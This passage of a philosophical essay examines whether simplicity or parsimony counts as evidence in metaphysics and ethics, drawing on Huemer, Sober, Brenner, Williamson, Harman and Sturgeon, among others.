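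Most physicalists today think an octopus could be in pain without having anything like our nerve fibers. They make only the weaker claim that mental states supervene on physical ones, which means that two individuals who are exactly alike physically must be alike mentally. Huemer argues that no experiment could refute this, because we can never establish that two people are exactly alike physically, and a tiny physical difference might go with a large mental one. The weaker claim is therefore safer, but evidence gives it little support for the same reason.

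Even the type physicalist's advantage is hard to measure. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Sober finds no defensible value for the probability that pain reports and C-fiber scans would go together if pain were not a brain process. The figure of 1/2 in the example is invented, and no data could correct it. The type physicalist can answer that any value below 1 gives some advantage. This seems right, but the advantage could be large or negligible.

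The critic's other evidence is the causal closure of the physical, the claim that every physical effect has a physical cause. Physicalism implies closure, but interactionist dualists deny it because they think nonphysical minds move bodies. If closure is true, that favors physicalism over dualism as a whole.

Huemer has two answers. First, physicalists faced with an unexplained brain event could always posit an undiscovered physical cause, so they don't risk refutation. Second, neuroscientists haven't yet found complete physical explanations of brain events, so we don't yet have the evidence that would favor physicalism. The first answer is weak because, as Huemer acknowledges, evidence can make a theory less probable without refuting it. The second treats the evidence as all or nothing, but each brain event that neuroscientists explain physically could be a little evidence for closure.

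But closure doesn't help against every dualist. Suppose physicalism has a probability of 1/2, and interactionism and epiphenomenalism have 1/4 each. Epiphenomenalists hold that sensations cause nothing, so they accept closure. If we became certain of closure, interactionism would drop to 0, physicalism would rise to 2/3 and epiphenomenalism would rise to 1/3, so physicalism would still be twice as probable as epiphenomenalism.

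Epiphenomenalism is also the view Smart most needed the razor against. The likelihood argument can help physicalists against the dualists they could already hope to refute by experiment. Even there, physicalism gains by making a riskier prediction, not by positing fewer kinds of thing, and a dualist whose risky prediction came true would gain in the same way.

### What would count against nominalism?

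Nominalists are in a worse position. Suppose the evidence is that some things are red and that some things resemble each other. A realist can posit a universal for whatever characteristics we find. Huemer argues that nominalists face a dilemma. If they can explain how a rose is red without positing redness, they could presumably have explained any other characteristic the same way, so evidence of this kind could not have refuted their theory. If they can't, the evidence refutes nominalism.

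Perhaps the evidence is instead that certain sentences about universals seem true, such as "Red is a color." Huemer considers three things a nominalist might predict:

- Such sentences will seem false or meaningless. But many of them seem true.
- We will be able to paraphrase the true ones without mentioning universals. This is a risky prediction, but so far it has not come true. "Everything red is colored" won't do as a paraphrase, for example, because everything red also takes up space, and red is not a kind of size or shape.
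- Neither of these. Then the nominalist has again ruled nothing out.

The critic answers that nominalists might be able to explain everything we have observed but not everything we could have observed. Jonathan Schaffer has suggested that properties could in principle separate from objects, so that a page's mass might drift away and leave its whiteness behind. Observing a mass separated from its object would presumably refute nominalism, so our never having observed one supports it.

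Nominalism can't gain much from our never having observed a loose mass, because few realists expect to observe one. If the probability of our having observed one by now is 0.001 on realism, then the probability of our not having done so is 0.999 on realism and 1 on nominalism, so the odds hardly change. A nominalist who did observe a loose mass might also call it a strange new object.

### A tie with nothing left to test

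Huemer leaves open that the razor might work better in other philosophical disputes. Willard (2013), in *Against simplicity*, gives a general reason to doubt this, at least for philosophers who follow Quine's method. They translate the best physical theory into formal logic and accept whatever must exist for the translation to be true. Two philosophers who disagree about whether there are numbers usually accept the same physics, but one translates it using numbers and the other tries to do without them. A translation that leaves out something physicists need to say can be rejected without appealing to simplicity. Simplicity serves as a tiebreaker when both translations express everything physicists need to say, but Willard argues that no observation can then confirm one side over the other.

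Metaphysicians also can't justify preferring simpler theories by pointing to simple theories that won in the past, because defeated views in metaphysics tend to come back. And they lack the shared assumptions that let scientists agree about what would confirm a theory.

Someone might reply that if physics turns out to be simple, metaphysics probably will too. Willard thinks this assumes that nature is uniform, which we believe because it is the simpler assumption. She then considers a stronger connection:

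1. Necessarily, if our best physical theories are simple, our best metaphysical theories are simple.
2. Our best physical theories are simple.

Therefore, necessarily, our best metaphysical theories are simple.

The argument is invalid because premise 2 could have been false. We can repair it by saying that our best physical theories are necessarily simple, but then we need to explain why they are. Willard suggests that the reason might be the principle of sufficient reason, on which everything has an explanation. An unnecessary entity would exist for no reason, so no such entities exist. Most philosophers reject this principle, partly because it seems to imply that nothing could have been otherwise. It also makes physics depend on metaphysics, whereas Quine's method starts from physics. So metaphysicians must either give up Quine's method or admit that their preference for simplicity isn't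 a metaphysical reason, in which case we can dismiss disputes that depend on it.

The weak point in this dilemma is its assumption that the conclusion must be necessary. If simplicity is evidence, it only has to make a theory more probable, and we can assign probabilities even to claims that are necessarily true or false. In *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, Brenner says he doesn't know the billionth digit of pi but is more confident that it is even than that it is 3, although the digit could not have been different. This shows that the razor could be evidence in metaphysics, but not that it is. We have a reason for our probabilities about pi, since five of the ten digits are even and only one is 3, and we would also need a reason to think simpler metaphysical theories are more probable.

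### An arbitrary double standard?

Brenner knows of no direct argument that simpler metaphysical theories are more likely to be true. But he argues that if simplicity is a sign of truth in science, it would be "objectionably arbitrary" to deny that it is one in metaphysics, unless there is a relevant difference. This also gives him an answer to Willard's charge of circularity, because he relies on the principle that we shouldn't treat two claims differently without a reason, rather than on a preference for simple metaphysical theories.

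The philosopher Amie Thomasson argues that scientists use simplicity only to choose among the few theories that have survived tests, while metaphysicians rarely have tests to narrow the field. Brenner replies that infinitely many theories survive any finite set of tests, and that even if only a few did, it is unclear why testing would make simplicity a sign of truth.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel proposes a different contrast. He thinks scientists use only the razor of silence, so they accept a theory with five entities without taking a position on whether there are others, while metaphysicians use the razor of denial and conclude that there are no others. Brenner's counterexample is common descent. Biologists reject the idea that living things have several independent origins, rather than taking no position on it, and Brenner thinks they do so largely because one origin is simpler.

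This is a good reply to Kriegel, but it helps Huemer's case. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code. We would expect this if they share an ancestor, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated lineages had each arrived at the same code. So biologists have a likelihood argument against separate origins. The nominalist has no similar argument against universals, and that looks like a relevant difference.

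Brenner must answer that likelihoods can't explain all of simplicity's value in science. He points out that for any evidence we have, some wildly complex theory entails it. Such a theory has a likelihood of 1, so we can reject it only by giving it a low prior. Huemer's explanation of the low prior is that a theory that specifies more details has more ways of being wrong. But this works only if we spread our probabilities fairly evenly over the possible details and don't start by favoring complex theories. If that starting point is just a basic preference for simplicity, Brenner can ask why it shouldn't also apply in metaphysics.

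### Simple theories that were false

Huemer and Brenner both assume that simplicity is a sign of truth in science. Bueno and Shalkowski (2019) deny this in *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, arguing that in several famous cases, scientists who trusted simplicity, unity and explanatory power would have moved away from the truth.

When Copernicus published his theory in 1543, Ptolemy's astronomy fitted the physics of the day, in which the Earth stood still. Copernicus had no physics to explain why a dropped stone lands at our feet if the Earth is moving, and he still needed epicycles, the small circles that planets were supposed to follow while traveling around larger ones. Bueno and Shalkowski conclude that theoretical virtues favored Ptolemy. Newton's physics later had all the virtues but was false. Quantum mechanics has been extremely successful, even though its original version conflicts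 with relativity and physicists still disagree about how to interpret it. In mathematics, Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic was simple and unified, but it contained a contradiction.

The Copernican case is less clear than they suggest. Lange reports that Sober thinks the evidence favored Copernicus in a way the likelihood argument can explain. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they are opposite the sun in the sky. If the Earth and the planets go around the sun, this must happen, because the Earth is closest to them then. Ptolemy could get the same result only by adjusting the motion of each planet to match the sun's.

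Brenner (2023), in *Theoretical virtues and the methodological analogy between science and metaphysics*, replies to the other cases that nobody thinks simplicity guarantees truth or that truth requires simplicity. He thinks simplicity raises a theory's prior probability, which later evidence can outweigh. Suppose Newton's theory starts out 99 times as probable as a more complicated rival, and astronomers then make observations that are 1,000 times as probable if the rival is true as they are if Newton's theory is true. The rival is now about ten times as probable as Newton's theory, but the original odds may still have been reasonable.

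This is correct about any single case. But if simple theories with very high priors kept turning out to be false, we would have reason to lower the priors of such theories. Bueno and Shalkowski would need to show that this happens often, which a few chosen examples can't do.

Brenner also argues that physicists relied on simplicity even when they rejected Newton. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington reported that starlight bends around the sun as Einstein had predicted. A follower of Newton could have said that gremlins had tampered with Eddington's instruments to produce those readings, a hypothesis that predicts them as well as Einstein's theory does. Brenner thinks that scientists didn't consider it because it is so needlessly complex, and that they dismiss such hypotheses without noticing.

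He is probably right that we need some preference of this kind among priors. But the gremlin hypothesis is a poor model for dualism. Its only purpose is to save Newton's theory from one set of readings, and it requires gremlins with just the right abilities and desires. The reasons for dismissing it apply to elaborate hypotheses tailored to the evidence. They could count against a dualist who posits thousands of separate laws linking brain activity to sensations, but they don't show that positing a second kind of thing counts against a theory in itself.

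### Simplicity outside ontology

Lange thinks Huemer and Sober reached their negative conclusions partly because they looked only at disputes about what exists. Philosophers also try to state the rules behind a practice we already have, such as reasoning or explaining. He argues that simplicity can count in that work for the same reasons it does in science.

One of those reasons is the likelihood argument. If two students hand in identical essays, the hypothesis that they collaborated is far better supported than the hypothesis that they worked independently, which would make the match an enormous coincidence. Lange sees a similar coincidence in Rudolf Carnap's view of the beliefs that can end a series of demands for reasons. These include beliefs that seem true by definition, such as that bachelors are unmarried, and very secure beliefs about the world, such as that there have been black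 dogs. Carnap thought that the first kind get this status from our linguistic conventions and the second kind get it from evidence. If he was right, two unrelated sources happen to produce exactly the same status. Quine rejected this view and thought that both kinds get their status from their central place among our beliefs.

Lange thinks that simplicity counts for less when philosophers seek a single account of all scientific explanations. Philosophers have described many kinds of explanation, including causal, mathematical and statistical ones. The power to explain is also much less specific than the power to end a series of demands for reasons, so it is less surprising if several unrelated things have it. In both cases Lange needs a match to be less probable if there are separate sources, but he doesn't need to assign exact probabilities.

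Carnap could reply that we found the match because we looked for it. We have countless beliefs about the world, and Quine picked out the few that share this status with beliefs about definitions. If a teacher searched millions of essays for one that matched a given page, finding it would be much weaker evidence of collaboration than a match found without such a search. How far this weakens Quine's argument depends on how many beliefs about the world have this status and how easily they could have lacked it.

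Lange's other reason is that similar features of very different systems have often turned out to have a common explanation. For example, moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet. Physicists before Einstein explained the two cases differently, but Einstein gave one explanation for both. In mathematics, Leibniz noticed that the formula for expanding a power of a sum, such as (*f* + *g*)³, has the same pattern as the formula for repeatedly differentiating a product, and mathematicians later found a common reason for both. Cases like these are some evidence that Quine is right to look for a common source.

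This version of the razor has an independent basis, because we can check how often such similarities have had a common explanation. But the cases we check need to resemble the one in dispute, and successes in physics and mathematics may not be a reliable sample for philosophy. The argument also supports preferring one explanation to two, which isn't the same as preferring fewer kinds of thing. A dualist could try to use it by proposing a single law that explains all the connections between brains and sensations.

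Lange hopes to extend his conclusion to questions about what exists. Suppose our best account of how scientists reason treats laws of nature as real constraints on events, while our best theory of what exists leaves such constraints out. We would then have to say that scientists reason wrongly, which Lange thinks we should be reluctant to say about a successful practice. But this argument seems to help the realist as much as the nominalist, because some successful practices, such as mathematics, seem to require that more things exist.

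### When the kinds of simplicity conflict

De Melo (2024) argues in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice* that we often can't tell which metaphysical theory is simpler. Nominalists have fewer kinds of thing than realists, but need complicated paraphrases to say what realists can say directly. Materialists have fewer kinds of thing than dualists, but must explain how something physical can be a thought or a pain. De Melo finds no common scale for comparing ontological and ideological parsimony, and no reason beyond taste or convenience to prioritize either. He suspects the same is true of much of philosophy, including ethics, and that many philosophical disputes may therefore never end.

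Lewis's defense of possible worlds illustrates the problem. He compared his worlds to the sets that mathematicians accept for the sake of a more unified theory, and concluded that "the price is right". Bueno and Shalkowski object that weighing advantages against disadvantages is a way to decide what to do, and that a theory's usefulness is no sign of its truth. Lewis could reply that having few basic notions makes a theory more probable as well as more useful. But then he would have to say how much defining "possibly" raises his theory's probability and how much adding the worlds lowers it, and nobody has proposed a way to work this out.

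De Melo's pessimism goes further than his argument allows. He complains that probabilities are not enough for metaphysicians, who want to know what there is, not what there probably is. But historians and physicists also have to settle for probabilities. And we don't need a common scale when one theory is simpler in some respect and no worse in any other. Brenner gives the example of compositional nihilism. If Sider is right that nihilists can drop tables and the notion of a part without adding anything in their place, their theory is simpler on any scale. Philosophers can at least examine the theories to see whether nihilists do have to add something.

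### Which appeals survive

Sober's position seems the most reasonable. According to Lange, Sober looked at appeals to parsimony in five philosophical disputes: about the mind, mathematical objects, God and evil, moral realism, and whether anything exists outside one's own mind. He concluded that relatively few philosophical appeals to parsimony measure up to the justified ones in science. He allows that such an appeal could have a justification that scientists have never needed, but admits that he often raises "an eyebrow" at arguments that depend on one.

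By this standard, type physicalists have a legitimate argument against dualists who leave open whether sensations go with particular kinds of brain activity, provided the correlations hold, though the argument's strength is uncertain. Physicalists also have a legitimate argument against interactionists, to the extent that neuroscientists find physical causes for what happens in the brain. Quine has a modest argument against Carnap. Smart's argument against epiphenomenalism fails if it only counts kinds of things, but his complaint about the many unexplained linking laws may survive. If universals explain nothing, nominalists can still use the razor to justify not asserting that universals exist, but not to justify denying it.

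Someone who wants to apply the razor more broadly has to explain why a world with fewer kinds of thing is more probable, or argue that our preference for fewer kinds is as basic as our preference for simple laws. The gremlin example and the examples from biology and astronomy don't establish either claim. If Huemer wants to confine the razor to cases where simple theories make sharper predictions, he has to explain our low priors for elaborate rivals without appealing to a general preference for simplicity. He also has to show that the two disputes he discusses are typical, since a defender of the razor needs only one good counterexample to show that parsimony can sometimes be evidence in metaphysics.

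## How far can the razor guide us when evidence is limited?

Someone who accepts the razor still has to decide how much to rely on it. Suppose we think simplicity makes H1 ten times as probable as H2 before we look at the evidence. If the evidence is 1,000 times as probable on H2, H2 ends up 100 times as probable as H1, and it hardly matters whether ten was the right figure. If the evidence is equally probable on both, H1 is still ten times as probable as H2, and that ratio comes entirely from our initial judgment about simplicity.

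Scarce evidence also makes it harder to discover that the prior odds were wrong. A weather forecaster who trusts simple models too much will soon make bad forecasts, but a metaphysician who makes the same mistake with theories may never find out. So the razor has the most influence where we are least able to check it. How worrying this is depends on where the prior odds come from.

### One power cut or two failures?

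Sometimes the odds come from ordinary facts about how often things happen, as in Huemer's example of the lamp and the computer. Suppose that over six months, or about 4,380 hours (262,800 minutes), there are four one-hour power cuts and each device has a 20% chance of failing.

If you are at home and both devices go off in the same minute, there are two explanations to compare:

- The chance that a power cut starts in a given minute is 4/262,800, or about 1 in 66,000.
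- The chance that the bulb burns out and the computer crashes in that minute is (0.2/262,800)², or about 1 in 1.7 trillion.

So a power cut is about 26 million times as probable as two failures. Now suppose you come home after six months and find both devices off. Assume for now that they would come back on after a power cut.

- The chance that a power cut is under way when you arrive is 4/4,380, or about 1 in 1,100.
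- The chance that both devices have failed is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25.

Two failures are now about 44 times as probable as a power cut.

One cause is simpler than two in both cases, but neither calculation uses simplicity, and adding it would make the answer less accurate. Someone who came home and treated the power cut as 100 times as probable because it is simpler would favor it by more than two to one, although on these figures it is the right explanation only about one time in 45.

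The two cases differ in how much you know. After six months you no longer have the times to the minute, so you can't count an exact match as evidence for the power cut. On Huemer's preferred account, the likelihood argument, a simple hypothesis gains little support when we have observed little, so the razor is a poor substitute for missing evidence. If simplicity works through the priors instead, it matters most when evidence is scarce.

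### Odds that depend on the language

Where we have no frequencies to go on, we might let simplicity set the prior odds, as Solomonoff's prior does by giving more weight to shorter programs. But a hypothesis's length depends on the language used to state it. *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002) illustrates this with an example from Nelson Goodman. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that". Suppose some people have no words for green and blue. They call a thing "grue" if it is green and the year is before 2050, or blue and the year is later, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2050 or green later. They would express the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue", and would need the longer "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen after that" for the first.

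Suppose Ada and Ben write two hypotheses, A and B, in different coding languages. A is 10 bits (binary digits) shorter than B in Ada's language and 10 bits longer in Ben's. If every extra bit halves the prior probability, Ada starts with odds of 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1 for A, and Ben starts with the same odds for B. The invariance theorem limits how far apart their odds can be, but the limit can be much larger than the gap in this example.

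Now suppose that each new observation is twice as probable if A is true as it is if B is true:

| Observations | Ada's odds | Ben's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for B |
| 3 | 8,192 to 1 for A | 128 to 1 for B |
| 10 | About a million to 1 for A | Even |
| 20 | About a billion to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for A |

After three observations, Ada and Ben agree about all the evidence and both prefer the shorter hypothesis, yet they confidently reach opposite conclusions. After twenty observations, both think A is almost certainly true.

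We could avoid the conflict by choosing a language, but Sober points out that we would then need a reason for the choice. We have one for emeralds. Nothing we know about what gives stones their color depends on the date, so "green" is a better word than "grue" for making predictions about them. It is much harder to say which basic notions a metaphysician should use.

### Rivals that make the same predictions

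Every green emerald we find before 2050 is equally probable on both of Goodman's hypotheses, so finding one doesn't change the odds between them. After that, the hypotheses make different predictions, and a few emeralds will be enough to decide between them. But some rival hypotheses never make different predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's theory predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction. If we start with odds of 1,024 to 1 that it is at rest, because zero seems the simplest speed, observations will never change those odds.

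Sober argues that the justification for using simplicity to choose between theories with different predictions does not apply when the predictions are the same. Simplicity would then need a different justification, and there may not be one.

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin warn against concluding too quickly that two theories will always make the same predictions. We need instruments and background assumptions to get predictions from a theory, and both change over time. They also argue that the evidence can support one theory better than another that makes the same predictions. For example, the better-supported theory might follow from a more general theory that has passed tests elsewhere.

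This argument doesn't give materialists a case against epiphenomenalism. If materialism followed from a well-tested theory, the tests would support it too. But the well-tested theories are those of physics, chemistry and biology, and an epiphenomenalist can accept all of them. The materialist has to add that nothing exists beyond what these theories describe, and the tests don't establish that.

We can deal with Newton's universe more easily, by making no claim about how fast it is moving. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks such claims should never have been part of the theory. A materialist can't do the same, because the claim they would have to drop is the one they and dualists disagree about.

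### When other things are not equal

Sober notes that two curves almost never fit the data equally well, so a principle that only breaks ties would be of little use to scientists. They also need to know how much fit to give up for a given gain in simplicity. The Akaike and Bayesian criteria set this trade-off differently. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists weigh virtues like fit and simplicity differently as a matter of taste. Sober replies that we can't know this without examining the particular proposals for weighing them.

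Sometimes it isn't even clear which hypothesis is simpler. Psychological egoists believe that everything we ultimately want is some benefit to ourselves. Pluralists believe that we also ultimately want good things for other people. Egoism is simpler if we count kinds of ultimate desire, since it posits one and pluralism posits two. But egoists must also suppose that whenever we want to help someone, we believe that helping will benefit us. Pluralists don't need to suppose this, so their view is simpler if we count the beliefs each view attributes to us.

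The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar problem in research on chimpanzees. Experimenters took food away whenever they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways the experimenters could not detect. Some psychologists conclude that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others can see. Skeptics think that chimpanzees need only learn how people behave, which credits them with fewer abilities. Defenders of mind reading answer that it explains many experiments at once, while skeptics need a new explanation for each.

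We don't always need to know exactly how much simplicity counts against evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that, before we consider the evidence, a theory's simplicity makes it between 2 and 100 times as probable as its rival. If the evidence favors the rival by 1,000 to 1, the rival is more probable anywhere in that range. If the evidence favors it by only 10 to 1, the theory could be anywhere from five times less probable than its rival to ten times more probable. When evidence is limited, a small disagreement about how much simplicity counts can lead to disagreement about which theory is true.

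### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The example of the lamp and the computer left out a third explanation. Many computers stay off after a power cut until someone restarts them. If yours does, the power cuts during the half-year would have shut it down, and only the bulb needed to fail. The chance of finding both devices off is then 0.2, five times the 0.04 for two separate failures. Two failures are a better explanation than a power cut that is still under way, but this third explanation is better than both.

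John Stuart Mill thought that two conflicting scientific hypotheses might both account for everything we know, while there were "probably a thousand more" that our minds were unfitted to conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about light. Even if an experiment refuted the theory that light is a stream of particles, this would not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something else.

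The razor ranks only the hypotheses we have. Suppose H1 is nine times as probable as H2. If there are no other possibilities, H1 has a probability of 0.9. But if there is an even chance that the truth is something nobody has proposed, H1 has a probability of 0.45, so it is probably false even though it is the best hypothesis we have.

Kyle Stanford thinks history gives us reason to take this possibility seriously. Physicists went from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's. In each period the evidence they had also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concludes that our best theories today probably also have alternatives that fit the evidence and that nobody has conceived. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, replies that we needn't give up a theory until someone produces a serious rival. This is good advice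 about which theory to work with, but it doesn't show that the true theory is among those we have conceived.

A defender of the razor could say that the missing hypotheses must be complicated, because we think of the simple ones first. This may be true of variations on a familiar idea. It is less plausible for new ideas, since the length of its description is not what kept Newton from thinking of curved spacetime.

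Philosophers can sometimes list every option by logic alone. For example, either universals exist or they don't. But an option on such a list can be very broad. "Something nonphysical exists" is true if any one of countless things exists, including things nobody has imagined. Showing that the familiar forms of dualism are extravagant therefore gives us only a limited reason to reject the broad claim.

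### Where the truth has been complicated

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought the razor was useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". This makes sense if evolution works by modifying whatever is already there, which is unlikely to produce simple mechanisms. Masi, in *The Obsession with Occam's Razor*, gives the example of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell, so biologists who wanted to explain all of evolution by mutation and natural selection had to add another process.

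Masi also lists cases from physics and geology in which the simpler view lost. We can't tell from this list how often the razor fails, because it leaves out the successes. A count of both would be useful. If the simpler of two otherwise equal hypotheses had been true in only three of ten comparable cases, we should start the next case with odds of seven to three against the simpler hypothesis.

The right comparison depends on the question as well as the subject. Biologists infer that the common ancestor of all birds had wings, because otherwise wings would have had to evolve many separate times. This is a sensible use of parsimony if wings rarely evolve. A biologist can accept this inference and still agree with Crick that the machinery inside a bird's cells is probably complicated.

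Some defenders of the razor say that we can prefer simple theories without assuming that nature is simple, and Huemer's argument from the number of theories is compatible with this view. But his argument favors only individual simple theories over individual complex ones. To judge whether there is one basic kind of thing or more than one, we still need to know how probable it is that the world is complex.

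Metaphysicians have no agreed record of past successes and failures from which to estimate how reliable the razor is. Neither the success of simple laws in physics nor the complexity of cells shows whether universals exist. In 1994 a group of earth scientists said their colleagues' commitment to simplicity was largely inherited from seventeenth-century theology. Someone who believes in a creator who prefers simple designs may still have a reason to expect a simple world, but everyone else needs a different reason.

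### Does thin evidence justify denial?

If we have no evidence that something exists, we can at least refrain from asserting that it does. To justify denying that it exists, we need to know how likely we were to find evidence if there was any.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a thing exists and a 0.9 chance that, if it does, we would have found a trace of it by now. Finding none lowers the probability that it exists to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09, so it is reasonable to deny that it exists. If there was only a 0.05 chance that we would have found a trace, because hardly anyone has looked, the probability falls only to about 0.49. If the thing leaves no traces, like Lewis's possible worlds, the probability stays at 0.5.

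We can sometimes deny a thing's existence without looking, because its prior probability is very low. For example, we don't need to search a room to deny that it contains exactly seventeen invisible angels. Sixteen, eighteen, or any other number would be just as likely, so the probability of exactly seventeen is very small. But this reasoning works only against specific hypotheses, and doesn't show that "there are universals" has a low prior probability.

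Nominalists hoped the razor would give them a reason to deny the entities that realists accept. Roche (2018) argues in *The Perils of Parsimony* that a more parsimonious theory is not in general more probable, even when other things are equal. If that is right, a nominalist whose theory is otherwise tied with a realist's needs some further argument to justify the denial.

### Fitting theories to intuitions

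When observations run out, philosophers often use judgments about imaginary cases as evidence. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly conclude that it is three o'clock. You have a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people would say that you don't know the time. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, and most think they refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

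Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, thinks philosophers rely too heavily on such verdicts. If we reject a theory as soon as one verdict conflicts with it, a single mistaken verdict can make us reject a true theory. If we have fifty independent verdicts, each with a 0.95 chance of being correct, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. So a theory that agrees with all of them is probably wrong somewhere.

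Philosophers who wanted to define knowledge responded to each counterexample by adding a condition or an alternative to the definition, and then someone found another counterexample. Williamson compares this to overfitting a curve to faulty measurements. He recommends theories with less room for adjustment. Because they can't accommodate every verdict about cases, a mistaken one is more likely to stand out. Powers's *Moral Overfitting* extends this worry to ethics.

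It is hard to say exactly how flexible a theory is. Williamson points out that a wave has three parameters (height, frequency and starting point), while a cubic curve has four. Yet a wave with a high enough frequency can fit all sorts of data that show no sign of a wave, so scientists would not usually prefer it to the cubic curve, even though it has fewer parameters.

Williamson's advice also doesn't always lead to a theory with fewer basic notions. He doesn't think we should go back to defining knowledge as justified true belief, which he regards as an artificial combination of unrelated conditions. He suspects there is no correct definition of the kind philosophers were looking for. In that case, we avoid a complicated definition by leaving "know" undefined, which adds to the theory's ideology.

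McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that the comparison with science fails because it confuses noise with bias. Noise consists of random errors, and a simple model helps because it doesn't bend to fit them. Bias consists of errors in a consistent direction, and McIntyre argues that when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, bias is usually the reason. If a thermometer's readings are sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, a smooth curve will probably be closer to the true temperatures than one that passes through every reading. But if the thermometer always reads three degrees too high, the smooth curve will be three degrees too high as well.

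Some of Williamson's own claims support this objection. He reports that ordinary people's verdicts on most thought experiments match those of philosophers fairly well, so people probably share the remaining errors. He attributes many of these errors to rules of thumb that all humans use. One such rule leads us to judge that taking a single grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. The simplest theory that fits these judgments is that one grain never makes the difference, and it implies that a single grain is a heap.

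Williamson still has a partial reply. If a rule of thumb misleads us in only three cases out of fifty, a simple theory that fits the other forty-seven will make those three stand out, even if everyone makes the same mistakes. But if the bias affects most of our verdicts, a simple theory will fit the bias. To find out which situation we are in, we need to know how people arrive at their verdicts, which we can't learn by comparing how simple the theories are.

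## What can the razor show in moral argument?

Moral philosophers test their theories against verdicts about particular cases, so they care how people reach those verdicts. Some think psychology and evolution explain the verdicts without appealing to moral truths, and conclude by the razor that we should not believe in moral truths. Others take most of the verdicts to be correct and use the razor to choose between moral theories, preferring one basic principle to a list of separate duties.

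### Explaining our judgments without moral facts

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the best-known argument against moral facts in *Ethics and observation* (1977). Harman grants that we can test moral principles in one sense, by comparing them with our judgments about cases. We judge that a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others should save the five, which supports the principle that we should always prefer one death to five. But we also judge that a doctor shouldn't cut up a healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones, which counts against it. Harman asks whether these judgments are evidence of any moral fact.

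Suppose a physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. Suppose you then see children setting fire to a cat and think, "That's wrong." To explain your thought, we need the children, the cat and your moral sensibility, which perhaps came from your upbringing, but we don't seem to need the wrongness of the act.

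A lecture handout from Harvard University (2022) points out that "observation" can mean either what someone observes or the act of observing it. A moral principle might explain why burning the cat is wrong, but Harman argues that it doesn't explain why you think so. Even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would be enough to explain what they did.

We can put the argument in terms of the razor:

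1. We can explain people's moral judgments by their psychology and the nonmoral facts they observe.
2. Adding moral facts does not improve the explanation.
3. We should not believe in things that add nothing to the explanation of what we observe.

Therefore, we should not believe in moral facts.

Harman thinks premise 3 is too strong. Nobody explains an observation by citing the average American, but we have evidence about the average American because facts about the average American are just facts about individual Americans. Simplicity can also be a reason to keep something we could in principle do without. Perhaps we could explain color vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and nerves, but we would still mention colors, "if only for the sake of simplicity". It is much easier to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue.

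It seems to Harman that nobody has defined moral facts precisely in terms of natural facts, and that mentioning them never makes a judgment easier to explain. He concludes that we must take seriously nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, but he doesn't conclude that it is true. He is right to stop there, because his premises, if true, show only that our moral judgments aren't evidence for moral facts. Showing that there are no moral facts would take a further argument.

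### Do moral facts explain anything?

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon rejects premise 2. According to his test, quoted in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would still have obtained had the assumption been false. Sturgeon supposes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and then asks what would have been different without them. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, so his depravity seems relevant to explaining what he did. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) discusses this example and that of Midshipman Woodworth, a naval officer whose bad character seems to explain his conduct.

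The burning cat example also passes the test. If what the children did had not been wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as burning a heap of rags, and you would not have thought it wrong.

Assuming that there are moral facts doesn't beg the question against Harman. He claims that whether your judgment is true is irrelevant to why you made it, and we can only examine this claim by considering a case in which the judgment is true. But the test is too easy to pass. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that pain causes nothing, can still say that without the pain, the brain process behind it would not have occurred, and you would not have cried out. So pain passes the test, although on their view it doesn't explain the cry. Similarly, if wrongness depends on suffering, your judgment will vary with the wrongness even if only the suffering affects you.

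Sturgeon has a better reply if depravity consists in natural traits such as cruelty and indifference, because those traits cause things and counting them as depravity adds nothing to the world. On this view moral facts are natural facts, and Harman agrees that this would save them from the razor. The reply doesn't help someone who thinks moral facts are something over and above natural facts.

Timothy Williamson's recent defense of moral truths seems to avoid the razor in a similar way. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson thinks that little is required for normative properties, such as being what one ought to do, to exist. If so, believing in them is hardly extravagant. Clarke-Doane objects that knowing such facts would not settle what to do. This is a serious worry for anyone who tries to satisfy the razor by making moral facts more ordinary,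 because people who care whether there are moral facts usually want them to guide action.

### An evolutionary rival

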